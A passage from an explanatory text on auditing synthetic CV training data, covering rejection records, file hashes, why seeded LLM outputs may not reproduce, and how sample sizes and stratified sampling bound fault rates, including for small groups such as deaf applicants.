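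| Rejected outputs | The full text and the reason for each rejection | Count whom the filter removed |
| Labels and reviewers | Who or what judged the CVs, with which instructions, and where they disagreed | Have other experts relabel a sample |
| Fingerprints | A hash of every file, including the rejected ones | Confirm that nobody has changed them |

An auditor can check the prompts, the dataset and the record of rejections against one another. If the prompts specified 14,000 hotel CVs and the dataset contains 10,000, the record should list 4,000 rejections. If it lists 3,100, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 900 CVs.

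The rejected CVs take little space to store. At about 4 kilobytes of text each, all 14,000 fit in 56 megabytes. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete them if the generator learned from real applications, because rejected CVs can reveal real applicants' personal details as easily as accepted ones can. The provider can then restrict access to the rejected CVs instead of deleting them. It can also identify reviewers by code and qualification instead of name.

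The provider can hash the list of hashes to get one fingerprint for the whole collection and include it in the technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years. The fingerprint is useful only if the provider keeps the CVs for as long, because no one can rebuild a text from its hash.

Software in the style of *Governance-as-Code* could check much of this automatically and block training if a prompt is missing or the counts don't add up. Paul and Nandy already require the source, annotators and filters for fine-tuning data, though their description doesn't mention rejected examples. Such a check would not detect a false entry, such as "reviewed by a recruitment expert" for a CV that nobody read.

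### Why a seed may not bring a CV back

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A formula generates these draws from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, model and exact calculations, the software makes the same draws and writes the same CV.

A provider that uses a model on a supplier's computers controls only part of this. The supplier may not accept a seed, may add hidden instructions to the prompt, or may update or retire the model. Even an unchanged model can produce different text, because computers round off decimals and the result depends on the order of addition:

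(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware splits up its sums, and so how it rounds them. The rounding differences usually have no effect. But suppose the software picks "managed" when the random draw is below 0.41371 and "supervised" when it is above, and the draw is 0.41370. If rounding moves the boundary to 0.41369, the word changes. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the CV may change too.

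If rounding changes one token in 10,000 and a CV has 500 tokens, about 5% of CVs will differ by at least one token. In a set of 10,000 CVs, nearly 500 hashes would no longer match, although the provider had done nothing wrong.

For hosted models, stored outputs therefore matter more than replay, because the ranker was trained on those outputs and a rerun would produce only similar data. An auditor can still compare percentages between the two sets. If 26% of 1,000 newly generated CVs contain a career break, but only 12% of the supposedly unfiltered originals do, the auditor should suspect that the provider left some out or that the model has changed. Exact replay is more realistic with an open-weight model and a saved copy of the software, so a mismatch is more suspicious.

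### What 300 faultless CVs show

Somebody still has to read the CVs. Reading all 10,000 would take one person more than 300 hours at two minutes each, so reviewers will normally check a sample. Suppose they read 300 CVs drawn at random and find no faults. If a share p of all the CVs were faulty, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1%, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. A fault rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20, so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of CVs checked, gives the same answer. Up to about 100 of the 10,000 CVs could still be faulty. If the reviewers had found a single fault, the limit would have risen to about 1.6%.

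The same arithmetic shows why a declared threshold needs its calculation beside it. In the chatbot case, employees reviewed 50 answers a day, which Paul and Nandy judged far too few to detect a "5% quality deviation" with 95% confidence. That phrase could mean seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, in which case 59 answers would be enough and 50 would succeed 92% of the time. It could also mean estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, which might take about 370 answers.

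The calculation for the CVs also assumes that the auditor, not the provider, draws the sample, and that reviewers notice every fault. Reviewers will miss some, and the auditor can measure how many by adding some CVs with known faults. If reviewers catch only 70% of those, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

A clean sample gives almost no information about small groups. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 CVs describe deaf applicants, and the generator gave every one of them an absurd career. The overall fault rate is 0.4%, well below the limit. A sample of 300 would contain 1.2 of these CVs on average and would have about a 30% chance of containing none. The reviewers could truthfully report that fewer than 1% of the CVs are faulty, even though all 40 CVs for deaf applicants are faulty.

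The remedy is to sample each group separately. For a group of 40, reviewers can read every CV, which takes 80 minutes. For ten larger groups, a limit of 1% in each would require reading 3,000 CVs in total, which takes 100 hours, while a limit of 5% would require 590 (59 per group) and about 20 hours. The provider should choose the groups before anyone looks at the CVs, and the generation record should state how many CVs the reviewers read from each group.

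Some faults cannot be found by reading CVs one at a time. Each of the 40 deaf applicants might have a believable career as a cleaner or warehouse worker, so no single CV would give a reviewer reason to object. Only a count of occupations by group would show that the generator had produced no deaf engineers.
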